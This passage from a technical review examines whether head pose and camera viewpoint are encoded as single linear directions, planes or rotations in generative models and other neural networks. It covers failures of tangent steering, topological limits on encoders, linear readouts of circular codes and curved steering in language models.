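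Larger steps can make up the missing angle, but no step reaches 90°. An actual turn of 60° needs a step of 1.73 instead of 1.05, which puts the code twice as far from the centre as it should be. For an actual turn of 80°, the code is 5.8 times as far out as it should be.

The model can produce two of the familiar failures. If the generator responds only to the angle, the head's turn slows and then stalls. If it also responds to the distance from the centre, the face may change or break up as the code moves into a region that training never covered. Rotating the two numbers instead of adding a vector would avoid both failures. The great-circle walk also rotates the code, but yaw there depends on only one of the two coordinates, so the head turns back.

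All these errors come from the bend in the path, so an open arc with the same bend would cause them too. A closed loop must bend through at least 360° in total, but it doesn't have to bend near the frontal view. If the codes formed a letter D, with the views from profile to profile along its straight stroke and the views from behind along its curve, a single pose direction would work over the whole 180° between the profiles.

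### Yaw and pitch in either order

Vectors have a further limitation when a head both turns and nods. Adding a yaw vector and a pitch vector gives the same code in either order, but the order matters for rotations about axes fixed in the room. If a head facing the camera turns 90° to the side and then rotates 90° about the horizontal axis that originally ran through its ears, the face still looks sideways and the crown points towards or away from the camera. In the opposite order, the face ends up looking straight up or down.

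For a yaw turn of $a$ and a pitch turn of $b$, let $\psi$ be the angle of the single rotation that would carry one result into the other. Then

$$\sin\frac{\psi}{4} = \sin\frac{a}{2}\,\sin\frac{b}{2}$$

Swapping the order of a 10° yaw and a 10° pitch changes the resulting pose by about 1.7°, which is less than the typical error of a pose estimator. The difference grows to about 15° when both turns are 30°, and to 120° when both are 90°. Pitch is usually small in portraits, and a 30° yaw combined with a 15° pitch gives a difference of about 8°. Order therefore matters little for ordinary edits but can matter for strong combined ones.

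Euler angles, the usual way of stating yaw, pitch and roll, avoid the conflict by fixing the order of the rotations in advance. "Yaw 30°, pitch 15°" then describes one orientation, regardless of which angle is set first, so a generator could in principle link one vector to each angle without contradiction. However, Euler angles are subject to gimbal lock, which makes pose labels ambiguous near profile.

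No choice of three numbers removes this problem for all orientations. *Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Any closed path in ordinary flat space can shrink continuously to a point, but the path of a full turn about a fixed axis cannot do so in the space of three-dimensional orientations.

### Topology in learned codes

Falorsi and colleagues studied how this mismatch affects autoencoders. In an autoencoder, an encoder converts a picture into a code and a decoder redraws the picture from the code. A variational autoencoder also keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution, usually a Gaussian. A Gaussian fills a solid blob, and a continuous encoder can't map a closed loop one-to-one onto a solid blob.

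A first experiment trained autoencoders on orientations, each converted into a list of 64 numbers. When the code was three ordinary numbers, which the decoder used as Euler angles, the reconstruction error was 14.7 and the encoder was discontinuous. With a code that can represent all orientations continuously, the error was 0.01 and the encoder was continuous.

A second experiment used a million pictures of a rotating cube with coloured faces. The score measures how poorly the model accounts for the pictures, so lower is better:

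| Code | Decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Gaussian numbers | Ordinary | 140.7 |
| 10 Gaussian numbers | Ordinary | 64.0 |
| 30 Gaussian numbers | Ordinary | 55.7 |
| An orientation | Ordinary | 123.6 |
| An orientation | Rotates a learned description of the object | 46.9 |

The code with the right shape performed best only with a decoder that rotated the object explicitly. With an ordinary decoder, it did worse than a code of 10 Gaussian numbers. In that Gaussian code, however, the orientations formed disconnected patches, and the cube jumped as the code moved between them. StyleGAN's code has 512 numbers, so it resembles the larger Gaussian codes more than the three-number one. It has room for every view, but the codes for those views need not form one connected loop.

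*Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018), a follow-up on the theory, derives conditions an encoder must meet to preserve the shape of the data and reports that these conditions agree with earlier experiments on orientations.

A stronger claim concerns disentanglement, which usually means storing pose in one part of the code and everything else in another. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny, 2021) proves that no continuous encoder can do this for all possible images when the transformations form a finite group, such as rotations of a flat picture in equal steps. Its simplest example is a picture of three pixels in a row, which can shift by one, two or three places, with pixels that leave one end returning at the other. Most such pictures have three distinct versions, so the pose part of the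 code needs three values. But an all-black picture looks the same after every shift, so the encoder can give it only one code instead of the three required.

The encoder's output must also change abruptly near every symmetric picture. For example, an equilateral triangle with a tiny mark on one corner looks almost the same after a 120° turn, but its pose code must change substantially.

Bouchacourt and colleagues also tested a code with the right shape for a rotation, in which two entries turned round a circle, as in the tangent model, while the others stayed fixed. It worked for some handwritten digits and failed for others. On 2,000 simple shapes, it often replaced the shape with a stereotyped one. A circle in the code is therefore not enough when many different objects must share it.

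Their alternative lets a rotation change the whole code. For a turn in $K$ equal steps, it divides the code into blocks of $K$ numbers and moves the numbers within each block by one place per step, so they return to their original positions after $K$ steps. This method learned rotations that the two-number circle could not. It also handled combinations of rotations and shifts, for which the order matters, by applying different operations in sequence.

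This theorem doesn't directly apply to head rotation, for several reasons, some of which Bouchacourt and colleagues give. A turn in depth hides parts of an object, so it is not a reversible operation on the picture. Portraits also exclude the awkward cases, since no portrait is blank and no head looks the same after a yaw of 120°. Finally, this result and that of Falorsi and colleagues both concern encoders, which a GAN does not have, so they are more relevant to the encoders that invert photographs than to steering.

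*Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), a later reply, questions how much the right shape helps in practice. It describes an autoencoder with a circular code, trained on pictures of a rotating L-shaped block. In two of the three training runs shown, the encoder first laid out the views in a figure of eight. Projecting this onto the circle cut it into two pieces, so nearly every view kept its own code, but the codes jumped twice over a full turn.

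An encoder can also go round its circle the wrong number of times. If $\psi(\theta)$ is here the code's angle for an object at angle $\theta$, the number of circuits is

$$\omega = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \frac{d\psi}{d\theta}\,d\theta$$

and a one-to-one encoder needs $\omega = 1$ or $\omega = -1$. A random starting network can have any whole number. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that gradual training cannot change it, provided the network's output never passes through the centre before projection onto the circle. Real training moves in discrete steps, so it can escape, but this may take a long time. Their remedy lets the code for one picture have several likely values during training. It raised the chance of finding the correct circle without guaranteeing it.

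### Why an angle's shape can't explain failure at 45°

The circle-to-line argument assumes a full turn, which portraits don't cover. Their views run from one profile to the other, forming an arc with two separate ends that is topologically equivalent to a line segment. Yaw varies continuously along this arc from −90° to 90°, with a different value for every view. The topology of a full circle therefore doesn't prevent a straight path from covering this range, and a generator trained only on portraits never learns that the circle closes.

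Periodicity also explains the pattern of failures poorly. It should cause trouble near the back of the head, where the two ends of the yaw scale meet, but Asperti and colleagues needed separate lines to the left and right of the frontal view, on the opposite side of the circle. Pitch is also an angle, but a straight line fails sooner for pitch than for yaw, as one would expect from pitch's narrower range in photographs.

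Periodicity isn't necessary for an edit to stall either. Jahanian and colleagues' zooms and shifts stopped having an effect at long distances in latent space, although an object's size and position don't cycle back to their starting values. A stall in yaw is therefore little evidence that yaw's periodicity is the cause. Periodicity constrains the edit only when the head has to turn past profile, around the back and return to its starting pose.

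### Cars and chairs

Cars are a better test because people photograph them from every side. In *Image GANs meet Differentiable Rendering for Inverse Graphics and Interpretable 3D Neural Rendering*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined a StyleGAN2 model trained on 5.7 million car pictures and found that the codes for the first four layers control the viewpoint. Changing only these codes produced the same car from another angle, while randomising only the other codes produced different cars from the same angle.

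The generator learned to draw cars over the full 360° of azimuth, the camera's horizontal angle around the object, without camera labels. A generator can therefore learn a full turn without labels, although three generators trained on heads without them never showed the back of the head.

Zhang and colleagues picked the codes for these views by hand rather than moving along one line. They chose the codes that gave the most consistent objects and sorted them into 12 azimuth classes. To control the camera continuously, they then trained a network to convert a camera position into 144 of the 2,048 numbers in the first four layers, and also fine-tuned StyleGAN. The experiment shows that W-type codes can represent a full circle of views, but not how the codes between the chosen views are arranged or what a straight path through them would produce.

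The linear readout in *LARGE* doesn't fill this gap, because its test on cars left out every view beyond 90° to either side. *LARGE* also warns that linearity is unlikely to hold for every attribute. InterFaceGAN's edits turn heads continuously even though its labels are binary, so *Ray Conditioning* (2023) goes too far in describing latent pose directions as capable only of binary changes, such as left-facing to right-facing. Its own method instead gives StyleGAN2 the camera ray for each pixel, and after training on views from all sides it can turn a car through 360° consistently. Chan and colleagues' EG3D also takes an explicit camera and handles cars from all directions.

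Giving a generator an explicit camera doesn't guarantee that it will learn a full turn. *RGBD-GAN* (2019) trained generators with a camera input but no pose labels, using a range of 120° for faces and 360° for cars. A method similar to HoloGAN, an earlier generator that rotates three-dimensional features, worked well on faces but did not learn a consistent full turn for cars. *RGBD-GAN* attributes another failure to the model's inability to distinguish the front of a car from its back. Unlike faces in portraits, cars pose a problem similar to that of the marked triangle, because two views half a turn apart look alike although their angles are very different.

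For chairs, the clearest evidence comes from a network that receives the angle as an input. In *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy, Springenberg and colleagues (2014) trained this network on 809 chair models, each drawn from 31 directions around the chair and at two heights. They supplied the sine and cosine of the azimuth because 0° and 359° are almost the same view but far apart as plain numbers. When they withheld views of some chairs during training, the network filled in the missing angles reasonably well, even for chairs shown from only one direction, although it lost details such as the shape of the armrests. It could do this because the training data showed other chairs from all sides.

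Other systems replace vector addition with operations that suit a rotation. *Learning Neural Representation of Camera Pose with Matrix Representation of Pose Shift* (2021) divides the full circle of car orientations into 36 positions, learns a vector for each, and uses matrices to move between them. *Equivariant Neural Rendering* (2020) trained a model on 50 views of each of 3,514 car models, spread evenly over a sphere, and generated plausible new views. Bouchacourt and colleagues cite this work as a practical success with rotation in depth, which their own theory does not cover.

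Recent image models can still confuse whole viewpoints. *DiTailed* (2026) asked several models to show an object from a particular side. Without special training, the average azimuth error was 19° for front views, 41° for left views and 36° for right views, where random guessing would give 90°. For nearly all the models, the distribution of errors had two peaks, and the models often misinterpreted the requested view, so an average error of 40° can come from a mixture of roughly correct views and completely wrong ones. These models follow text prompts rather than latent directions, so the errors may come as much from confusion about whose left is meant as from difficulty in drawing the view. *DiTailed* also trained a version of Qwen-Image-Edit for the task, which controlled the angle precisely.

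None of these studies moved a car's code far along one fixed direction and plotted the car's azimuth. If the line winds round the circle, the azimuth would rise through 360° and start again while the car stayed the same. If the views lie round a centre, as with two Gaussian numbers, the azimuth would level off before 90° on either side. If the azimuth rose and then fell, the car would be turning back through views it had already shown.

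## What a successful linear readout shows about an angle

Linear readouts predict yaw well near the frontal view, and it is tempting to conclude that the network represents yaw as a line. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. A linear readout would do badly if the codes lay on a curve.
2. The test faces cover the range of angles that the conclusion is about.
3. The network uses the information that the readout finds.

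### A linear readout of a circle

The circle model, with the code for yaw $\theta$ at $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, shows that a linear readout can do very well on a curve. A linear readout of this code is a weighted sum of the cosine and the sine, plus a constant. If the poses are spread evenly from $-T$ to $T$, the cosine doesn't help, because it is the same for left and right turns. The best readout is therefore a multiple of $\sin\theta$, and

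$$R^2 = \frac{\left(\dfrac{\sin T - T\cos T}{T}\right)^2}{\dfrac{T^2}{3}\cdot\dfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \dfrac{\sin 2T}{2T}\right)}$$

with $T$ in radians. The numerator is the squared covariance of $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and the denominator is the product of their variances.

| Range of yaw | Best linear readout | $R^2$ | Root-mean-square error | Error at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | $61°\sin\theta$ | 0.999 | 0.7° | 1.9° |
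| ±60° | $64°\sin\theta$ | 0.997 | 1.7° | 4.7° |
| ±90° | $73°\sin\theta$ | 0.986 | 6.3° | 17° |
| ±180° | $115°\sin\theta$ | 0.61 | 65° | 180° |

The codes lie on the same circle in every row, and only the range of poses changes. For small ranges, $1 - R^2$ is about $T^4/525$, so halving the range divides it by 16. A high $R^2$ on an arc therefore doesn't show whether the codes lie on a line or a circle.

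The same calculation applies to the $R^2$ of 0.92 in *LARGE*. If yaw has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, in radians, the circle gives

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sinh \sigma^2}$$

which is 0.9994 for a standard deviation of 14°, the rough estimate for those portraits. A perfect circle would account for less than 1% of the variation that the line left unexplained. It would also add a root-mean-square error of only about 0.3°, so it is no surprise that a degree-5 polynomial did no better than a line.

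A left-right classifier is even weaker evidence about the shape. The horizontal line through the circle's centre separates heads turned right from heads turned left, so a classifier could be 100% accurate over the full 360°. But the distance from this line is $\sin\theta$, which is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°, so a face near the front and a head seen mostly from behind would get the same value.

### Tests that can tell a line from a circle

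One useful test is to fit the readout on small angles and use it to predict large ones. On the circle, a readout fitted within ±45° gives these estimates:

| True yaw | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 30° | 43° | 53° | 61° | 53° | 0° |

If the codes lay on a line, every estimate would be correct. On the circle, the estimate at profile is 29° too low, much more than the typical error of a pose estimator.

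The sign of the error can also help identify the cause. In the example of the generator trained without heads beyond 60°, yaw levels off while the latent code keeps moving. A line fitted to near-frontal heads then gives about 80° for a head turned only 60°, so the estimate is too high instead of too low.

This comparison needs latent codes of ordinary, unsteered faces, because steering can reverse the sign of the difference. For example, if the codes lie on a circle and steering follows the tangent for an intended 90° turn, the readout gives 96° but the head turns only 58°.

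*LARGE* did not test whether a line fitted on small yaws also works on large ones. Linear readouts covering a wider range of angles exist for face-recognition networks. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020) fitted a linear regression to labelled yaws ranging from one profile to the other, using 3,231 people, and tested it on 300 others. This tests whether the readout works for new people, but not for new angles. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image* (2016) also found that linear classifiers could recover yaw and pitch from such networks with surprising accuracy.

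Face generators other than StyleGAN can also support a linear readout. *X2Face* (2018) describes a network that animates one face using another and encodes the pose in 128 numbers. A linear readout of these numbers estimated yaw, pitch and roll only slightly less accurately than a network trained for the task.

Predicting the cosine and sine instead of the angle is another way to detect a bend. If the codes lie on a line and the poses are evenly spread to both sides, the best linear prediction of the cosine is a constant. On a circle, linear readouts recover both numbers exactly, and the angle follows from

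$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat{s}, \hat{c})$$

where $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the predicted cosine and sine, and atan2 is the arctangent that uses both signs to find the correct quadrant. As *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) explains, this covers all 360° without a jump.

Success on this test shows that the codes curve as the head turns, but not that they form a closed loop. For example, if the codes lie on the parabola $(\theta, \theta^2)$, which never closes, a linear readout still explains 99.7% of the variation in the cosine over ±90°. Distinguishing the parabola from a circle requires views of the head from behind.

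Researchers have used the cosine and sine of the head-pose angle to train estimators rather than to test a finished network. *Deep Directional Statistics* (2018) reviews "biternion" networks, which output this pair and were at the time the best on several head-pose datasets. Their accuracy shows that the pair is a good output format, but not that a generator trained without pose labels already arranges its codes in a circle.

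A third test is whether a full turn ends where it started. This is trivial for a network that only encodes images, because the same image always gives the same code. The test is informative for steering, where one can apply 36 turns of 10° and compare the last face with the first. The views in between also need checking, because a great-circle walk returns to its starting code without showing the back of the head. A generator trained only on portraits can't pass, whatever the shape of its latent space, because it never learned those views.

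Finally, one can steer the head and measure the result. The closest test on heads comes from *Injecting 3D Perception of Controllable NeRF-GAN into StyleGAN*, which compared StyleGAN's images with those of a 3D generator at several pose angles. It used a pose detector to measure the difference in pose and ArcFace to check identity. These are the right measurements, but the paper applied them to learned pose controls. Testing a fixed pose direction would also require moving along it until the head stops turning and plotting yaw at each step.

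### Camera direction in vision models

The best recent evidence on wide angular ranges concerns camera direction rather than head pose. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) studied eight pretrained vision models, including image generators and networks that match pictures with text. The pictures showed a red and a blue sphere from all around. Ding adjusted the camera so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels, so a readout could not use their positions. The pictures still contained perspective, shading and shadows.

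Ding first tested for a plane. For each camera path, he subtracted the average features from each view's features, and then fitted

$$\tilde{h}(\alpha) \approx W \begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\alpha$ is the viewing direction and $\tilde{h}$ is what remains of the features. The matrix $W$ has two columns, which span the plane, and it is the same for every scene. This predicts the features from the angle, which is more demanding than predicting the angle from the features, because a readout can ignore everything that doesn't help.

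In new scenes, the plane explained 41% to 87% of the remaining variation in the difference between the two spheres' features. All eight models therefore contained a shared plane, but in some of them much of the variation lay outside it.

Ding also fitted linear readouts of the cosine and sine to single pictures. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 had the strongest plane, at 87%, but the least accurate readout, with an average error of 6.5° on new camera paths close to those used for fitting. The model MAE had a plane of 53% and an average error of 2.1°. A readout's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how simply the network arranges the angle.

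The readout also needs a comparison with simple visual cues. Ding trained a small network on only the measured sizes and shapes of the spheres and their shadows. Near the original camera positions, its error was 2.4°, about the same as that of the best models. Farther away, its error rose to 63°, while seven of the eight models had errors between 6° and 8° and the eighth, Stable Diffusion 3, had an error of 22°.

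This is good evidence that the models encode more than a few visible measurements. But Ding moved the cameras to new positions without holding out a range of viewing directions for testing, so the experiment does not show that a readout fitted on small angles can predict large ones.

The shared plane disappeared when Ding replaced the spheres with scans of real household objects. Each pair of objects had its own plane, which explained about a quarter of the variation along a new camera path. If faces behave like these objects, each person's codes could form a circle without all the circles lying in the same plane.

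In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) fitted readouts to the vision components of models that answer questions about pictures. They rotated pictures or objects in steps of 1° and predicted the sine and cosine of the angle. The average error was below 3° for every set of pictures, including those that covered the full 360°.

The rotations were in the plane of the picture, so they correspond to roll more than to yaw. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers fitted a separate readout to each scene and randomly assigned 80% of the angles to training, which left most test pictures within a degree or two of a training picture. When they rotated the background, the estimates of the foreground object's angle became nearly random.

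Reading exact angles can be much harder in other settings. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested linear readouts in three question-answering models, using pairs of views of an object. The readouts' accuracy was 100 out of 100 for detecting whether a rotation had occurred, but only 13.0 to 15.7 for identifying the exact angle.

### Readable information that the network doesn't use

A readout may find information in a network that the network doesn't use for its output. Gopinath and colleagues asked one of their models how far each of 180 pictures of a dog had been rotated, and the model output 90° for 149 of them. The linear readout of the same model's vision component estimated the rotation with an average error of 0.67°.

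Ding tested whether PixArt-α, one of the image generators, used its plane. Removing the plane from the features at one layer raised the readout error at the next layer from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions, which together carried slightly more variation, raised it only to 9°. Later layers therefore got much of their information about the viewing direction from the plane.

But when Ding set the plane's coordinates to a view rotated by 90° or 180°, the viewpoint moved by at most about 7°, while the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture changed. A different method, which changed the picture until the readout gave the requested direction, mostly recoloured the spheres. Ding's explanation is that the readout used only the spheres, which cover 5% of the picture, whereas the viewpoint also depends on the floor and background.

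StyleGAN's pose directions do better on this point because moving the latent code along them turns the head. They act on early layers that affect the whole image. But this supports the third premise only over the range of angles where the edit works.

### Steering along a curve

Language models offer the clearest comparison of straight and curved steering. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year. Moving a model's internal state around the circle changed its answer predictably.

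In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths between such codes. They averaged the internal states for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve took the model's answers through the days in order, whereas moving in a straight line from one day to another skipped the days in between.

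The straight path in this experiment is a chord, which connects two points on the curve. A pose direction is more like a tangent, which starts on the curve and leaves it. On a circle, a chord from −60° to 60° passes the frontal view at half the correct distance from the centre, while a tangent moves outside the circle. Because a chord ends at a valid code, the path can fail in the middle and still work by the end.

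Curved paths also helped with letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which are not periodic. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's outputs differed from its usual ones. For ages, this score was 13.49 on straight paths and 5.21 on curved ones (lower is better). So a straight path can fail because the codes are curved, even when the variable has two separate ends.

Their visual example uses a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Along a straight path between two positions, the car in the decoded pictures was blurred and then jumped to the end. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill.

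The codes for the car's position formed a closed loop even though position is not periodic, because the two ends of the track had similar codes. A loop in latent space therefore does not by itself show that the variable is an angle. The pictures are better evidence than the reported match between the network's internal geometry and its output, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for position from distances between the same internal codes.

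Other methods try to find the curve with less supervision or adapt the direction to the code. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns a curved surface from unlabelled internal states. *Curveball Steering* (2026) moves in one direction through a transformed space, so the direction and step size vary in the original space. It reports that the best direction differs between regions of the original space, as the measurements of W's warping also suggested.

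An edit that keeps a face on a curve must also preserve the person's identity. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the model's state with a point on the fitted curve. If that curve were fitted to average codes for each yaw, the same replacement would turn the person into an average face. *PVP* (2023) avoids this by using video to build a separate set of StyleGAN codes for each person. A small network converts yaw and pitch into weights for combining those codes. The paper notes that ordinary editing directions can move a code outside this set and seriously degrade the image.

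### A direction, a plane or a rotation

There are three simple ways to describe a turn of $\delta$. With one pose direction, the turn adds a vector:

$$w' = w + \delta n$$

With a plane, the code contains a cosine and a sine, and the turn replaces them with the values for the new angle:

$$w' = w + P\big(u(\theta + \delta) - u(\theta)\big), \qquad u(\theta) = \begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta \\ \sin\theta\end{bmatrix}$$

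where the columns of $P$ span the plane. The current yaw $\theta$ has to be known, and the added vector depends on it. With a rotation operator, the turn multiplies the code by a matrix:

$$w' - m = R(\delta)\,(w - m)$$

where $m$ is the centre of the rotation. Turns then combine correctly, since $R(a)R(b) = R(a+b)$, and $R(360°)$ leaves the code unchanged.

Finding a plane for one object is only weak evidence for the plane description. Any smooth closed path of codes can be written as a sum of waves, called a Fourier series:

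$$w(\theta) = m + \sum_{k \ge 1} \big(a_k\cos k\theta + b_k \sin k\theta\big)$$

The terms with $k=1$ usually give a plane in which the codes trace a circle or an ellipse. Ding notes that a plane within one scene is therefore expected. A single plane that works for many scenes and accounts for most of the variation is more informative.

If an object looks the same from the front and the back, all terms with odd $k$ vanish, so a linear readout can't recover $\cos\theta$ or $\sin\theta$, although it may recover $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$. This may complicate the readout for cars, whose front and back views can look alike.

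A rotation operator can include the other terms by rotating each pair of coordinates by $k\delta$. Bouchacourt and colleagues do this implicitly when they shift numbers within a block, because a cyclic shift is a combination of such rotations. One operator can also rotate codes that lie on different circles, so it might work where every object has its own plane, though Ding did not test this.

| Description | What it can do | Evidence on head pose |
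|---|---|---|
| One direction | Read and steer over a limited arc | Accurate readouts and edits near the frontal view |
| Plane | Read and steer through a full turn | Estimators trained to output cosine and sine, but no test of a full turn in StyleGAN's codes |
| Rotation operator | Combine turns and return to the start | Jin and colleagues used rotation matrices for small turns |

For head pose, the evidence best supports a single direction, partly because researchers have mostly tested angles at which all three descriptions predict nearly the same result. For example, Jin and colleagues improved slightly on a straight direction in tests with turns of at most 18°.

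### What should count as a linear representation?

Researchers disagree about whether to call a plane containing a circle a linear representation. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, notes that people have used the term to mean at least three things: that examples of a concept differ along a shared direction, that a linear readout can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it.

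On the narrow view, every feature is a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists circular codes for days and months as counterexamples to this strong claim. The claim is easy to test because such counterexamples can refute it. The weaker claim that some features are directions is very hard to refute, because one can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features.

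Chris Olah argues for the broader view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where the number of dimensions matters less than whether features combine by addition. He says his team's earlier definition confused being one-dimensional with being mathematically linear. In the sense he prefers, representing two features together means adding their vectors, and a stronger feature has a longer vector. A circular representation can be linear in this sense if positions around the circle represent different values and distance from the centre represents strength.

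Engels and colleagues partly agree. They call their circles linear because the circles lie in a flat space with few dimensions, and non-linear because that space has more than one dimension.

Yaw fits Olah's definition awkwardly. Every head has exactly one yaw, so it's unclear what a stronger version of a 30° turn would be. Adding two vectors also doesn't add their angles. On a circle, the vector for 30° plus the vector for 60° points towards 45° rather than 90°, and is 1.93 times as long as either.

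*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggests that some features store trigonometric values along directions and may not behave linearly in the mathematical sense. But it also shows that ordered circles can arise when a network compresses features that each have a single direction, so a circle alone doesn't refute the narrow view that every feature has only one direction.

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that avoids part of the dispute. For a given model, layer, feature, set of data and permitted error, the feature is linearly represented if some weighted sum predicts it within that error. Meeting this definition does not show that the model uses the feature, which has to be tested with an intervention.

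Under this definition, the answer can depend on how one writes the angle. Over a full circle, no linear readout predicts $\theta$ accurately, but two linear readouts predict $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ exactly. Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear readouts were 62% to 75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

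Claims about head pose are clearer when they say either that yaw is linearly readable in degrees over a stated range, or that its cosine and sine are linearly readable over a full turn. Neither claim implies that adding one vector will turn the head through that range.

### Conditions for using one direction

The angular range that one direction can cover depends on the permitted error and on the task. If the codes lie on the circle and an error of 5° is acceptable, a linear readout fitted to evenly spread poses works up to about 60° to either side. Steering along the tangent works only up to an intended turn of about 40°, which puts the code 22% too far from the centre. Reading works over a wider range because it uses codes that already lie on the circle, while steering has to create new ones. The range in a real generator may be wider or narrower, depending on how strongly its path bends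 and which poses its training photographs covered.

Covering more angles than the task needs can reduce accuracy. *6D Rotation Representation For Unconstrained Head Pose Estimation* (2022) notes that the full-range estimator WHENet performs worse than a version restricted to yaws between −90° and 90°, and suggests that ambiguous pose labels may be the cause. A single number for yaw may therefore be the better choice for ordinary portraits.

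Combining turns is the hardest task. Ten steps along a fixed direction end at the same point as one step ten times as long, so splitting a large turn into small ones does not reduce the error. Adding a yaw vector and a pitch vector is good enough for small edits, but large combined turns need an operation whose result depends on the order of the turns.
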